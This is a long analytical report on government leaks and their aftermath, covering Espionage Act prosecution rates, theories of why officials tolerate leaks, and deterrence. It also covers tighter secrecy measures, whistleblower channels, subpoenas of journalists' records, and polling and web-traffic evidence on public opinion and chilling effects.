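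Bolton did not give secrets to the press, so his case is not a leak in the usual sense, but it bears on whether the law treats senior officials and junior staff alike. Judge Chuang said there could not be two sets of rules. Gosztola (2026), in *Espionage Act Now An Even Bigger Political Weapon*, thinks there still are two, and calls the prosecution retribution against a critic of the president. The evidence for retribution is mixed. Bolton is a prominent critic, but the investigation began before Trump returned to office, Bolton admitted the offence, and Chuang was an Obama nominee. The Comey case looks more like retribution, since prosecutors in Trump's first term had looked at the same leak and declined to act.

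### How many referrals lead to charges

An agency that thinks a leak broke the law can send the Justice Department a crimes report, also called a leak referral. The department traditionally asks the agency eleven questions, including how widely the information had circulated and whether the agency would declassify it for a trial. Many cases end at this stage, because hundreds of people had access to the information or because the agency does not want to confirm the story in court.

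Agencies sent the Justice Department 315 leak referrals from 2009 to 2016, or about 39 a year, according to department figures released under the Freedom of Information Act. They sent 120 in 2017, 88 in 2018 and 71 in 2019. If the Obama administration brought eight cases, as Pozen's count suggests, about 2.5% of the referrals from 2009 to 2016 led to charges. From 2017 to 2019, prosecutors charged five people under the Espionage Act with leaks to the press or WikiLeaks: Winner, Albury, Hale, the former CIA programmer Joshua Schulte and the intelligence analyst Henry Frese. That is 1.8% of the 279 referrals in those years. Over the whole period, the share is about 2%.

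This is only a rough estimate. Prosecutors often file charges years after a leak, so some of the leaks happened outside the period in which the defendants were charged. Sterling's dated from before 2009, for example, and Hale's from Obama's second term. Observers disagree about which cases to count, though adding two or three would still leave the share close to 3%. The estimate also excludes people who lost a job or a clearance without facing charges.

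The number of referrals does not reliably measure leaking, because agencies report only the disclosures they notice and choose to pursue, and more than one agency may report the same story. An agency also has little reason to report a leak that it suspects came from its own leadership. The count depends too on what the Justice Department asks for. In August 2017 Attorney General Jeff Sessions announced a campaign against leaks, which probably encouraged agencies to send more reports that year. The fall to 71 by 2019 might mean that Winner's arrest and later prosecutions had deterred leakers, but it might equally mean that agencies had tired of filing reports that led nowhere. Even the lower figure was well above the Obama-era average.

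### Why officials tolerate leaks

The usual explanation for the small number of prosecutions is that leakers are hard to catch and trials risk exposing more secrets. Pozen thinks these obstacles explain only part of the pattern. He argues that the government could stop many more leaks than it does, and that senior officials tolerate leaks because a leaky system serves their interests.

Pozen's argument starts with plants, authorised disclosures that work best when readers cannot tell them from leaks. If the government stamped out real leaks, everyone would know that any remaining story sourced to an anonymous official was a message from the White House, and would trust it less. Leaving real leaks unpunished therefore makes plants more credible. Many disclosures are what Pozen calls "pleaks", which fall between the two because the officials who make them have no clear permission to speak but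 their superiors would not really object.

Pozen finds that leaks also help information move between agencies that share it poorly, ease some of the problems caused by overclassification, and reassure Congress and the press that a secretive presidency is not hiding everything. Officials control leaking with informal penalties, which Pozen thinks have largely replaced prosecution.

The theory fits several facts that the difficulty of catching leakers does not explain, such as the scarcity of even administrative penalties, which need no public trial. It is hard to test because outsiders cannot easily tell whether officials tolerated a leak or failed to punish it, and officials have good reason not to admit to tolerance. If Pozen is right, the threat of prosecution falls mainly on people whose disclosures serve no one powerful, usually junior staff. Bolton and Comey are exceptions, but both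 had left office and fallen out with the president by the time prosecutors charged them.

### Does prosecution deter leaks?

Officials regularly describe these cases as warnings. When Albury pleaded guilty, the prosecutor called it "a reminder to those who are entrusted with classified information", according to the Federation of American Scientists (2018). After Williams's arrest, an official offered the case as a "message to any would-be leakers", according to The Dissenter's *DOJ Targets Fort Bragg Whistleblower With Espionage Act Prosecution*. Such warnings protect secrets only if insiders expect to be caught and weigh the penalty before acting. The people deterred must also be those whose leaks would have done harm, and those who still leak must not turn to bulk or anonymous releases that do more damage than a conversation with a reporter.

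The risk of prosecution varies greatly with how a person leaks, although the referral figures alone suggest that it is tiny. In Winner's case, the FBI found that six people had printed the report and that only she had emailed the news outlet from her work computer. The evidence against Brinksman is similar. According to U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *CIA contractor charged with leaking classified reports to journalist* (2026), no more than six people had visited the newsletter from his workplace, and investigators identified only him as having opened all five secret reports and all five articles. A senior official who describes a widely known program over lunch leaves no comparable evidence. The odds of being caught are therefore probably high for a junior employee who opens or copies a restricted file, and low for the senior officials Pozen thinks the system protects.

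Some leakers knew the penalty and went ahead. On the day Harp's work came out, Williams wrote that she "might actually get arrested", and added that she had known the risk throughout her career because "they tell you everyday", according to the Department of Justice. Ellsberg expected to spend the rest of his life in prison. These cases show that deterrence sometimes fails, but not how often, because people who were deterred don't appear in court records. Research on ordinary crime generally finds that the likelihood of punishment deters people more than its severity, so better access logs, which make leakers easier to identify, may discourage more leaks than longer sentences would.

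The best evidence that prosecutions silence people comes from journalists who oppose them. Scott Shane of the *New York Times* told the Committee to Protect Journalists in 2013 that most of his sources had discussed information in a grey area between classified and unclassified, and that they had become afraid to do so. Gary Pruitt, the head of the Associated Press, said the same year that trusted sources had grown nervous even about stories unrelated to national security. After the Comey charges, a *New York Times* spokesman said the paper knew "from experience" that such cases are meant to discourage sources. News organisations have an interest in saying this, and the sources rarely speak up. But Shane and Pruitt were describing their own dealings with sources, and if they are right, prosecutions deter much talk that is lawful or harmless.

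The government replies that insiders promised to keep secrets and can report wrongdoing through official channels, so the law is meant to frighten them out of breaking that promise. In the Department of Justice's *U.S. Government Contractor Arrested for Allegedly Leaking National Defense Information* (2026), CIA director John Ratcliffe declared "absolutely zero tolerance for leaking" and warned of danger to sources, operations and officers. The government's argument is fair where a leak would expose an agent, but it does not address Shane's complaint about conversations that border on secret matters, and it depends on the official channels working.

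The threat of prosecution may not stop the most harmful leakers, and it probably deters careful employees more than reckless ones. The law makes no allowance for motive, so a careful employee who has found illegal conduct faces the same statute as someone showing off. The careful employee is also more likely to read the law, consult a lawyer and decide to keep quiet. Teixeira, who caused one of the most damaging leaks of recent years, seems to have given the consequences little thought. However, some people with strong moral convictions will accept prison, as Ellsberg was ready to.

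It is also uncertain whether prosecutions push leakers towards bulk or anonymous release. Manning copied the war reports and cables in early 2010, before most of the Obama-era cases, so those cases cannot explain the largest release of that period. Snowden's case better supports the idea. He later told Al Jazeera that there would have been no Edward Snowden without Thomas Drake, who had complained through official channels and was later prosecuted. Snowden took a large archive and left the country before he was publicly identified.

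Sentencing may also encourage larger leaks. Winner received more than five years for one document, so a person who has decided to leak may think there is less to lose by taking many. Judges do punish volume, however, as the sentences of Manning and Teixeira show. Someone afraid of being traced through a reporter can also avoid reporters. Rahman's documents appeared on a pro-Iranian social media account, which had no editor to consider a request to withhold them. Prosecutors said the leak led Israel to delay its strike on Iran, according to The Intercept (2025).

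## Tightening secrecy after a leak

Unlike a prosecution, which punishes one leaker, tightening secrecy affects everyone who still has access. The aim is for the next would-be leaker to find fewer files to copy, leave more traces or have more trouble talking safely to a reporter. Officials can do much of this by internal order, without approval from a judge or Congress, and can start within days.

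### Limits on access and copying

Chelsea Manning copied war reports and diplomatic cables from a secret military network with hundreds of thousands of users. The cables were on the network because officials had wanted soldiers and diplomats to share more information after the September 11 attacks in 2001. When WikiLeaks began publishing the cables in November 2010, the State Department disconnected its cable database from the network. The Pentagon stopped most of the network's computers from writing to discs and memory sticks.

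In October 2011 President Obama signed Executive Order 13587, which requires every agency with classified computer networks to run an insider-threat program. Through these programs, agencies monitor cleared staff and their computers to detect or discourage leaks and spying. Under standards issued the next year, agencies log what their staff do on classified networks and combine those logs with personnel and security files. Analysts look for odd behaviour, such as an employee downloading files unrelated to their job, and refer it for investigation. Agencies also train staff to report worrying behaviour by colleagues.

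Edward Snowden's leak showed how uneven these defences were. He was a system administrator, so moving files was part of his job. Reuters reported in October 2013 that the NSA had not yet installed its newest monitoring software at his site in Hawaii because the network there was too slow. Keith Alexander, the NSA's director, responded to the leak with a two-person rule, under which an administrator could not copy sensitive data or enter a server room without a second authorised person, so a leaker would need an accomplice or an inattentive colleague. Alexander also planned to replace about 90% of the agency's roughly 1,000 administrators with automated systems.

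Three years later the Pentagon's inspector general found that the NSA had left some server racks unlocked and had not effectively cut the number of people with special access. The CIA found similar failings in a 2017 internal review of the theft of its hacking tools, for which Joshua Schulte went to prison. Staff had shared administrator passwords, and the agency had no effective controls on the use of removable drives.

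Even when access logs work, investigators may use them to identify a leaker only after a leak, as they did with Reality Winner. In Jack Teixeira's case, supervisors in the Air National Guard had noticed him looking at intelligence he did not need but did not report all they knew. The Air Force later disciplined 15 people. Monitoring may have prevented other leaks, but the known failures came more from neglect than from a lack of rules.

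### Polygraphs and prepublication review

In June 2012 James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, told the agencies that give polygraph tests to add a question about leaking. A polygraph records breathing, sweating and blood pressure while a person answers questions. In 2003 the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, explained why polygraphs work badly for screening employees. It imagined testing 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, with a polygraph more accurate than it thought realistic. If examiners set the test to catch eight of the spies, 1,598 innocent people would also fail. Adjusting the test so that only 39 innocent people failed would let eight of the ten spies pass.

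Leakers are presumably more common than spies, but even with 100 leakers among the 10,000, about 95% of those who failed at the stricter setting would be innocent. Agencies value polygraphs partly because they can frighten people into confessing or into not leaking, but Aldrich Ames passed two while he was spying for Moscow.

Prepublication review targets people who write openly under their own names. Current and former officials with access to sensitive intelligence must submit books, articles and even some speeches to their agencies, which remove anything they consider classified. For many, the duty lasts for life. The Supreme Court enforced it in *Snepp v. United States* (1980). Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, had published a book on the fall of Saigon without submitting it. The government did not claim that the book contained secrets, but the Court still let it take all his earnings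 from it.

Five former officials later argued that the review rules were too vague and gave censors too much discretion. The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected their challenge in 2021 in *Edgar v. Haines*. The review of John Bolton's memoir suggests that their complaint had merit. In 2020 a career official concluded after months of work that the manuscript no longer contained classified information. The White House then ordered a second review by a political appointee, who disagreed. A judge refused to block the book because copies had already shipped across the country, though he thought Bolton had probably broken his agreement by not waiting for written clearance.

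### Britain changes the law after an acquittal

In 1984 Clive Ponting, a senior official at Britain's Ministry of Defence, sent a member of Parliament documents about the sinking of the Argentine cruiser *General Belgrano* in the Falklands War because he believed ministers were misleading Parliament about it. Prosecutors charged him under section 2 of the Official Secrets Act 1911, which made it a crime to disclose almost any official information without permission. The section allowed disclosure to anyone the official had a duty "in the interest of the State" to tell, and Ponting argued that this included a member of Parliament. The judge told the jury that the interest of the state meant the policy of the government of the day, which left Ponting almost no defence, but the jury acquitted him in February 1985.

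Ponting's acquittal and the *Spycatcher* affair persuaded ministers to replace section 2. The Official Secrets Act 1989 covers far less information, mainly on intelligence, defence, foreign relations and crime, and prosecutors must usually prove that a disclosure was damaging. But it dropped the wording that Ponting had relied on and provided no public-interest defence. The Act is strictest on intelligence officers, for whom any unauthorised disclosure about their work is a crime, even if it does no harm. The Law Lords confirmed in 2002 that David Shayler, a former MI5 officer who had disclosed information to a newspaper, could not argue that he had acted in the public interest.

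So the law became narrower for ordinary civil servants and stricter for spies. A civil servant who leaked what Ponting did might still be acquitted, since prosecutors would struggle to show that two-year-old facts about a sunken ship had damaged Britain's defences. A trial can also be awkward for the government. In 2004 prosecutors dropped their case against Katharine Gun, a GCHQ translator who had leaked an American request for help in spying on United Nations delegations before the Iraq War. Her lawyers had asked to see the government's legal advice on the war.

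In 2020 the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, recommended a public-interest defence and an independent commissioner to receive complaints from officials. The National Security Act 2023 included neither. It replaced the older espionage laws and allows life imprisonment for obtaining or disclosing protected information for a foreign power or to benefit one. The Official Secrets Act 1989 still governs most leaks to the press, with a maximum sentence of two years.

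### The official alternative to leaking

American intelligence employees who want to report wrongdoing without leaking mainly rely on the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998, which works in stages:

1. The employee takes an "urgent concern", such as a serious abuse or a false statement to Congress, to an inspector general, an agency's internal watchdog.
2. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether it seems credible and pass it to the head of the agency.
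3. The head has seven days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees.
4. If the inspector general rejects the complaint or misreports it, the employee may approach the committees directly, but only after telling the agency head and following instructions on how to do so securely.

The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 did not itself protect anyone from retaliation. Presidential Policy Directive 19, which Obama signed in October 2012, forbade agencies to punish whistleblowers by dismissing them or revoking their clearances. It also let whistleblowers appeal to a panel of outside inspectors general. Congress wrote much of this into law in 2014. Contractors, as Snowden was when he leaked, did not get comparable protection until 2018.

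The most public test of this process began in August 2019, when an intelligence officer complained that President Trump had pressed Ukraine to investigate a political rival. The inspector general found the complaint credible and urgent. The acting director of national intelligence did not forward it to Congress within seven days, because Justice Department lawyers advised that the law governing such complaints did not cover the president's conduct. Lawmakers learned of the complaint only because the inspector general told them it existed. They demanded it and received it in late September. Trump dismissed the inspector general the following April.

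Less prominent complainants have had more trouble. In 2018 the Daily Beast reported on an unpublished official review which found that investigators had upheld only one of 190 retaliation complaints at six intelligence agencies, after 742 days. Some of the others may have been unfounded, but an employee who knew those numbers would have little reason to trust the process. Monitoring can also undermine that trust. In 2014 the intelligence agencies' inspector general told Congress that CIA security staff had read emails about pending whistleblower complaints during routine checks of the agency's computers. The 2011 order bars insider-threat programs from targeting lawful whistleblowing, but the software still collects whistleblowers' emails along with all the others.

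### The pursuit of reporters' records

Investigators can also look for a source through the reporter. In *United States v. Sterling* (2013), the Fourth Circuit held that the reporter James Risen had no legal privilege to refuse to testify about his source. Prosecutors eventually stopped seeking his testimony and won without it. Because the courts offer reporters so little certainty, their protection depends largely on the Justice Department's own rules, which date from 1970. According to Lawfare, Attorney General John Mitchell introduced them after an outcry over the government's pursuit of a *New York Times* reporter who covered the Black Panthers. Under the rules, prosecutors were to weigh the harm to the press against the needs of justice.

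Attorneys general have rewritten the Justice Department's rules on obtaining journalists' records three times since 2013, twice to restrain prosecutors. That year the department disclosed that it had secretly obtained two months of Associated Press phone records, which the news agency's chief executive called a "massive and unprecedented intrusion", according to The Independent. Eric Holder responded by requiring more senior approval. Merrick Garland went much further in 2021, after reporters at the *Washington Post*, CNN and the *New York Times* learned that prosecutors had obtained their records in the last year of Trump's first term. His policy, which became a formal rule in 2022, barred prosecutors, with few exceptions, from using subpoenas and similar tools against journalists for possessing or publishing classified information obtained through newsgathering, according to the Reporters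 Committee for Freedom of the Press' *DOJ announces plans to revoke news media guidelines*.

Pam Bondi revoked that policy in April 2025. The Department of Justice's *Policy Regarding Obtaining Information From, or Records of, Members of the News* (2025) states that Garland's limits had "unduly hindered" efforts to subpoena journalists, and restores a version of the older rules. The attorney general must normally approve each demand. The information should be essential to the case, investigators should have tried other sources, and the reporter should get advance notice. But the attorney general can waive notice and negotiation by finding, for instance, a grave risk to national security. The department also classes the rule as a statement of policy, so an attorney general can weaken or remove these protections without public consultation.

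On 14 January 2026 FBI agents searched the Virginia home of Hannah Natanson, a *Washington Post* reporter, while investigating the contractor Aurelio Perez-Lugones. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press calls it the first search of a reporter's home in a national-security leak case. Agents took two laptops, a phone, a portable drive, a recorder and a watch. Magistrate Judge William Porter had rejected earlier versions of the warrant as too broad before approving one that covered only records connected with Perez-Lugones since October 2025. The government had some reason to seek the devices, since it had evidence that the two had exchanged secrets on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, and set their messages to disappear after a day.

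But the devices also held records of Natanson's dealings with other people. She had relied on more than 1,200 confidential sources at over 120 agencies and offices, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026). Prosecutors proposed that a "filter team" of government staff outside the investigation sort the files and pass on only what the warrant covered. Porter rejected the plan in February. He compared it to putting a fox in charge of a henhouse, according to U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Washington Post reporter’s home searched by FBI, devices seized* (2026), and decided to review the files himself.

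Porter also criticised prosecutors for not mentioning the Privacy Protection Act of 1980 in their warrant application. The law generally forbids searches for a journalist's work materials unless the journalist is a suspect, and favours subpoenas, which a newspaper can contest before handing anything over. Judge Anthony Trenga upheld Porter's decision in May. The government had argued that a judge lacked the expertise to recognise classified information, but Trenga thought Porter could identify it with search terms and help from both sides. The ruling kept the government from looking through material about Natanson's other sources, but it could not undo the seizure or reassure people who had already heard about it.

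In September 2025, freelance reporter Matthew Cole and Dave Philipps revealed in the *New York Times* that Navy commandos had killed several unarmed North Koreans in 2019 during a failed mission to plant a listening device. In February 2026, prosecutors subpoenaed Cole for his testimony and two years of notes, according to U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Freelance reporter subpoenaed for testimony, notes in leak investigation*. The subpoena became public only in August. A magistrate judge recommended rejecting Cole's challenge to it, and Cole has objected. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Court should quash subpoena issued to New York Times freelancer* (2026) argues that the demand is too broad because it would expose two dozen confidential sources. The district judge had not publicly ruled by early December.

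Investigators had also asked AT&T for Cole's phone records and obtained an order for LinkedIn data on him and four *Times* reporters, according to U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *NY Times reporter has phone records targeted in ongoing leak investigation*. LinkedIn appealed, and on 10 November 2026 the Fourth Circuit unanimously told the trial judge to narrow the order. Kunzelman (2026) reports in *Appeals court limits order for LinkedIn to disclose journalists' communications* that the order covered 18 months in which the journalists had worked on nearly 1,000 stories, and that it would have exposed every confidential source they had contacted on the site. Judge J. Harvie Wilkinson, who had voted in 1988 to uphold Samuel Morison's conviction, wrote that prosecutors may not "scoop up reporters' records wholesale".

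The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Federal appeals court blocks broad demand for journalist records in leak investigation* (2026) quotes the group's president calling the decision "a big deal." The decision limits broad searches of a reporter's contacts, but the judges refused LinkedIn's request to cancel the order altogether, and a narrower order may still identify the source investigators want.

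The department has also backed down without a ruling. In June it withdrew grand jury subpoenas to reporters at the *Post* and the *Wall Street Journal* without explaining why, according to *Justice Department withdraws subpoenas that sought reporters’ grand jury testimony* (Durkin Richer and Tucker, 2026). In July it subpoenaed *Times* reporters who had written about weak defences on the president's new aircraft, and the Pentagon announced a joint task force with the department to find leakers. *Todd Blanche targets press, leakers as acting attorney general* (U.S. Press Freedom Tracker, 2026) records officials' insistence that they are after sources, not reporters, which matters to reporters who fear prison but hardly helps sources who fear exposure.

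### What tighter secrecy costs

When the State Department disconnected its cables from the military's classified network, it made another leak like Manning's less likely, but it also cut off soldiers who had a use for the cables. The 9/11 Commission had blamed agencies for withholding information that others needed. Agencies tend to return to that habit after each major leak, and nobody has published a good measure of what they miss as a result.

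Tighter rules also encourage overclassification. An employee who marks a document too low, or discusses it too freely, may lose a clearance and a career, while one who marks it too high risks almost nothing. Closer monitoring increases this difference in risk. Justice Potter Stewart warned in the Pentagon Papers case that "when everything is classified, then nothing is classified", because people stop taking the markings seriously. If he was right, some measures meant to prevent leaks will eventually make them more likely.

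It is harder to show that strict secrecy drives dissenters to the press. Snowden said he had raised concerns with more than ten colleagues and superiors, but the NSA said it could find only one relevant email, a question about legal authorities. Officials concluded that he had never really tried the proper channels. George Ellard, the NSA's inspector general, said in 2014 that Snowden could have come to him and that his office might have explained what Snowden had misunderstood. Two years later, an outside panel set up under Obama's directive found that Ellard had retaliated against a whistleblower, a finding he contested.

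Whatever the truth of that case, Ellard's remark about Snowden points to a limit in the system. Inspectors general look for broken rules. By 2013 the secret FISA court had approved the call-records program, and the intelligence committees knew about it. An employee who thought they were all wrong had no one else inside the government to tell.

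## Public opinion and trust after major leaks

People who take a secret to the press usually hope that the public will demand change. In his first filmed interview, in June 2013, Edward Snowden said his greatest fear was that nothing would change. Polls give some idea of how Americans reacted to him and to earlier leakers, but they are easy to misread because pollsters ask about different things.

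Public opinion after a leak includes attention (how closely people follow the story), approval of the program (whether they think the government should be doing what the leak exposed), and opinion of the leaker (whether they think the source did right and deserves punishment). Trust in government is a much more general judgment, which people can hold without having heard of the leak. These opinions often diverge. In June 2013, about half of Americans thought Snowden's leak served the public interest, yet more than half wanted him prosecuted.

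### Vietnam and the Pentagon Papers

Gallup polled Americans on 25–28 June 1971, while court orders still barred the *New York Times* from publishing more of the Pentagon Papers. According to Gallup (2021), 57% had heard or read about the articles. Only those people were asked whether the newspapers had done the right thing, and they said yes by 58% to 29%. About a third of all adults had therefore heard of the articles and approved of publication. Democrats approved by 60% to 25%, and Republicans, whose president was suing the newspapers, by 50% to 36%.

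The Pentagon Papers leak had no visible effect on opinion of the Vietnam War itself. From 1965, Gallup regularly asked whether the United States "made a mistake sending troops to fight in Vietnam" (Hall, *Gallup Polls #3*). Newport and Carroll, in *Iraq Versus Vietnam*, trace the share who said yes from 24% in 1965 to 53% in August 1968 and an average of 55% in 1969 and 1970. It reached 61% in May 1971, the month before the leak. The next reading, in January 1973, was 60%, according to Pew Research Center's *Judged Vietnam Had Been a Mistake When U.S. Troop Withdrawals Began* (2007). The one-point difference is within the margin of error, which was about three points for samples of at least 1,000.

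Most Americans had turned against the Vietnam War well before the Pentagon Papers were published, so the leak mainly confirmed what they already thought. But Gallup's polls were twenty months apart and could have missed a brief rise in opposition. American troops were also coming home in those months, which might have reduced opposition if the Papers had not been published.

### The CIA and the FBI in 1975

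Gallup found that the share of Americans with a highly favourable view of the CIA fell from 23% in 1973 to 14% in 1975, after Seymour Hersh had exposed its domestic spying and while Congress was investigating. The FBI's figure fell from 71% in 1970 to 52% in 1973 and 37% in 1975.

Hersh's story probably contributed, but it can't explain the whole decline, because the FBI had lost 19 points before he published. The Watergate scandal, which involved former CIA officers and an acting FBI director who had destroyed evidence, also unfolded between the 1973 and 1975 polls.

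### How wording changed the answers on surveillance

The polls on NSA surveillance gave widely varying results, partly because pollsters described the programs so differently.

| Date and pollster | Sample | What the question described | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2006, ABC News/*Washington Post* | About 1,000 | Secretly listening to terrorism suspects' calls and reading their emails without court approval | 51% | 47% |
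| 11 May 2006, ABC News/*Washington Post* | 502 | Collecting call records to identify terrorism suspects, without listening to conversations | 63% | 35% |
| 12–13 May 2006, *USA Today*/Gallup | 809 | Building a database of billions of dialled numbers to investigate terrorism | 43% | 51% |
| 6–9 June 2013, Pew/*Washington Post* | 1,004 | Secret court orders to track millions of Americans' call records | 56% | 41% |
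| 12–16 June 2013, Pew/*USA Today* | 1,512 | Collecting telephone and internet data as part of anti-terrorism efforts | 48% | 47% |
| 17–21 July 2013, Pew | 1,480 | The same | 50% | 44% |
| 15–19 January 2014, Pew/*USA Today* | 1,504 | The same | 40% | 53% |
| November 2014 – January 2015, Pew | 475 | Monitoring American citizens' communications | 40% | 57% |

Two polls in May 2006, both taken after *USA Today* reported on the NSA's collection of call records, found levels of support for the program that differed by 20 points. ABC and the *Post*, which conducted the first poll, told respondents that nobody was listening to the calls, while the second poll's question included the size of the database. ABC and the *Post* also polled on the day the story appeared, before most people had heard much criticism of the program.

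In June 2013, two Pew Research Center polls used different wording for their questions about government data collection. *Public Says Investigate Terrorism, Even If It Intrudes on Privacy* (2013) mentioned court orders and covered only telephone records. *Public Split over Impact of NSA Leak, But Most Want Snowden Prosecuted* (2013) left out the courts and added internet data, which people were less willing to let the government collect. In the first poll, 52% opposed letting the government monitor everyone's email to prevent terrorism, and 45% supported it. Officials and critics could therefore each find a respectable poll that showed the public on their side.

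Pew also asked, without naming any program, whether the government should investigate terrorist threats "even if that intrudes on personal privacy" or stay out of people's privacy even if that limits investigations. Americans chose investigation by 65% to 32% in January 2006, 68% to 26% in November 2010 and 62% to 34% in June 2013. Pew concluded that the revelations had not changed basic views, but it had interviewed people within four days of the first story, when few could have absorbed the news.

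The three polls from June 2013 to January 2014 that used the same wording are better evidence of a change. Support held steady for about six weeks, then fell by ten points over the autumn as newspapers published more of Snowden's files. The decline may reflect the continuing stories more than the first revelations. But a federal judge also ruled against the call-records program in December, and President Obama announced changes to it on 17 January, while Pew was still interviewing.

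### The president's party

Many Americans judged surveillance according to who was president. In January 2006, under George W. Bush, 75% of Republicans and 37% of Democrats found the NSA's wiretapping acceptable. In June 2013, under Barack Obama, 52% of Republicans and 64% of Democrats accepted the tracking of call records.

Some of the people whose views reversed between 2006 and 2013 could have been applying a consistent principle. The 2006 program had bypassed the courts, and the 2013 question mentioned court orders, so a Democrat who cared mainly about judicial approval had reason to answer differently. But Pew and Gallup also asked people whether they would feel their privacy had been violated if they learned that the government had their records. The share of Republicans who said yes rose from 28% in May 2006 to 68% in June 2013, while the share of Democrats fell from 77% to 53%. Because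 these shifts largely cancelled out, the overall figure rose only from 57% to 63%.

The shift was smaller on the question about monitoring everyone's email, which Pew had asked in July 2002. Republican opposition was 13 points higher in 2013, and Democratic opposition was 8 points lower. The earlier poll came less than a year after the September 11 attacks, so this comparison is also imperfect. Even so, a leak seems to persuade the president's opponents more easily than his supporters.

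### Opinion of WikiLeaks and Snowden

In a December 2010 Pew poll, taken after WikiLeaks began publishing the diplomatic cables that Chelsea Manning had supplied, 53% of respondents said the release harmed the public interest and 29% said it served the public interest. Pollsters asked about WikiLeaks more often than about Manning, so this is only an indirect measure of opinion of her.

The public viewed Snowden's leak more favourably than the WikiLeaks cables. In June 2013, 49% said his leak served the public interest and 44% said it harmed it, with almost no difference between the parties. Many people could imagine their own telephone records in the NSA's files, and 54% thought the government had probably collected data about them, whereas the cables mostly concerned foreign leaders. This difference in content seems to explain the reaction better than any general softening towards leakers,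 because 54% still wanted a criminal case against Snowden and 38% did not.

People under 30 were more sympathetic. They thought, by 60% to 34%, that the leak served the public interest, and half of them opposed prosecution. Yet only 12% of them were following the telephone story very closely, compared with 33% of people aged 50 and over. By January 2014 overall public opinion had hardly changed: 45% thought the leak served the public interest, 43% thought it did harm, and 56% favoured prosecution.

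The June poll also found that 53% believed the surveillance had helped prevent terrorist attacks. Pew finished interviewing two days before Keith Alexander gave Congress his count of more than 50 cases, so that figure could not have influenced the responses.

### Did any leak damage trust in government?

Since 1958 pollsters have asked Americans how often they trust the government in Washington "to do what is right". *Public Trust in Government* (Bell, 2025) combines results from Pew and several other organisations. The table gives the share who answered "just about always" or "most of the time" in the nearest suitable polls by the same organisation.

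| Leak | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon Papers, June 1971 | 54% (December 1970) | 53% (October 1972) |
| CIA domestic spying, December 1974 | 36% (December 1974) | 33% (October 1976) |
| Warrantless wiretapping, December 2005 | 32% (early December 2005) | 32% (late January 2006) |
| Diplomatic cables, November 2010 | 24% (September 2010) | 29% (February 2011) |
| Snowden, June 2013 | 20% (late May 2013) | 17% (November 2013) |
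| Discord documents, April 2023 | 20% (May 2022) | 16% (June 2023) |

None of these changes is large enough to attribute to a leak. Each poll has a margin of error of roughly three or four points, and differences in pollsters' methods add more variation. In October 2011 Pew found trust at 20%, and two weeks later CBS and the *New York Times* found it at 10%. The fall after Snowden's leak also followed a 16-day government shutdown in October 2013, which gave people another reason to be dissatisfied with the government.

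Answers to the same question do shift with larger shocks. Trust fell from 77% in 1964 to 62% in 1968, during the escalation in Vietnam, and from 53% in 1972 to 36% in 1974, when Watergate coincided with a recession. It rose from 31% in January 2001 to 55% that October, after the September 11 attacks. Trust also shifts with elections. Between May 2024 and September 2025, as the presidency passed from Joe Biden to Donald Trump, trust fell from 35% to 9% among Democrats and rose from 11% to 26% among Republicans, leaving overall trust at 17%. *Let's play a drinking game* (2026), a Government Executive commentary, adds that falling trust is not unique to government or to Americans, which makes it harder still to blame on American leaks.

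Survey questions about trust in government could miss damage done by a leak. By 2013 only a fifth of Americans trusted the government, so most of the people likely to be angered by Snowden's files already distrusted it. People can also think less of one agency without changing their view of the government as a whole, as they seem to have done with the CIA in 1975.

The Pentagon Papers may also have reduced trust indirectly. The White House set up a secret unit to pursue Daniel Ellsberg, and some of the men who burgled his psychiatrist's office later took part in the Watergate break-in. If that reaction to the leak helped bring about Watergate, it reduced trust in the government far more than the documents did.

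### Searches and Wikipedia reading

People also told pollsters that the disclosures had changed their behaviour. In a survey by Pew Research Center (2015), 25% of those who knew about the surveillance programs said they had changed their use of technology "a great deal" or "somewhat". The figure was 18% for email and 17% for search engines. People can easily report a change they haven't made, so researchers examined what people did online for evidence of a chilling effect, in which people avoid lawful activity because they fear the authorities are watching.

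*Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (Marthews and Tucker, 2014) compared Google searches in eleven countries before and after June 2013, using 282 terms that independent raters had judged for sensitivity. Searches for terms that might get someone into trouble with the US government fell by about 5%. Priceonomics gives "dirty bomb" and "nerve agent" as examples, and reports that foreign users also cut back on personally embarrassing searches while Americans did not. At least among Americans, fear of the US government explains this pattern better than a general concern for privacy does.

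The study has several weaknesses. Its data ended in December 2013, so it could not test for a lasting effect. Google supplied relative search volumes, not counts. The study had no comparison group of users whom the news could not have reached. Some people may also have reacted to surveillance by switching search engines rather than by avoiding the subject.

Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, raised these objections and tried to address them by using Wikipedia, which publishes actual page views. He took 48 English articles that matched terrorism keywords on a Department of Homeland Security list, such as "suicide attack" and "eco-terrorism". They drew 81 million views between January 2012 and August 2014. He also asked 415 internet users how likely they would be to avoid each topic if they knew the government was watching. The average was 2.62 on a scale of 1 to 5, so people were only somewhat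 wary of the topics.

Penney used an interrupted time series, which fits one trend line before an event and another after it:

views in a month = β₀ + β₁ × (months since the start) + β₂ × (1 after June 2013, otherwise 0) + β₃ × (months since June 2013) + error

Here β₀ is the starting level, β₁ is the original monthly trend, β₂ is the sudden change in June 2013, and β₃ is any change in the trend afterwards. A lasting chilling effect should make β₂ negative and keep views below the level the old trend would have reached.

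Views of the Wikipedia articles studied fell immediately by about a third. Fighting in Gaza in November 2012 and July 2014 distorted this result by sending readers to the article on Hamas. Without that article, the immediate drop was 24%, and monthly views went from rising by 41,421 a month to falling by 26,092 a month. Total English Wikipedia traffic also fell by about 15% in June 2013, so fear of surveillance would account for roughly ten points of the drop.

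He then compared the 30 most sensitive articles with articles on less worrying subjects. Views of the sensitive articles fell by 26%. Views fell by 19% for articles about domestic security agencies, which was not statistically significant, and by 2% for articles about infrastructure. After a correction for the way each month's traffic depends on the previous month's, the falls were 25% for the sensitive articles and 7% for the security ones. *Detecting and Gauging Impact on Wikipedia Page Views* (2019) describes these comparison groups as a much more robust control for outside events than a simple before-and-after test.

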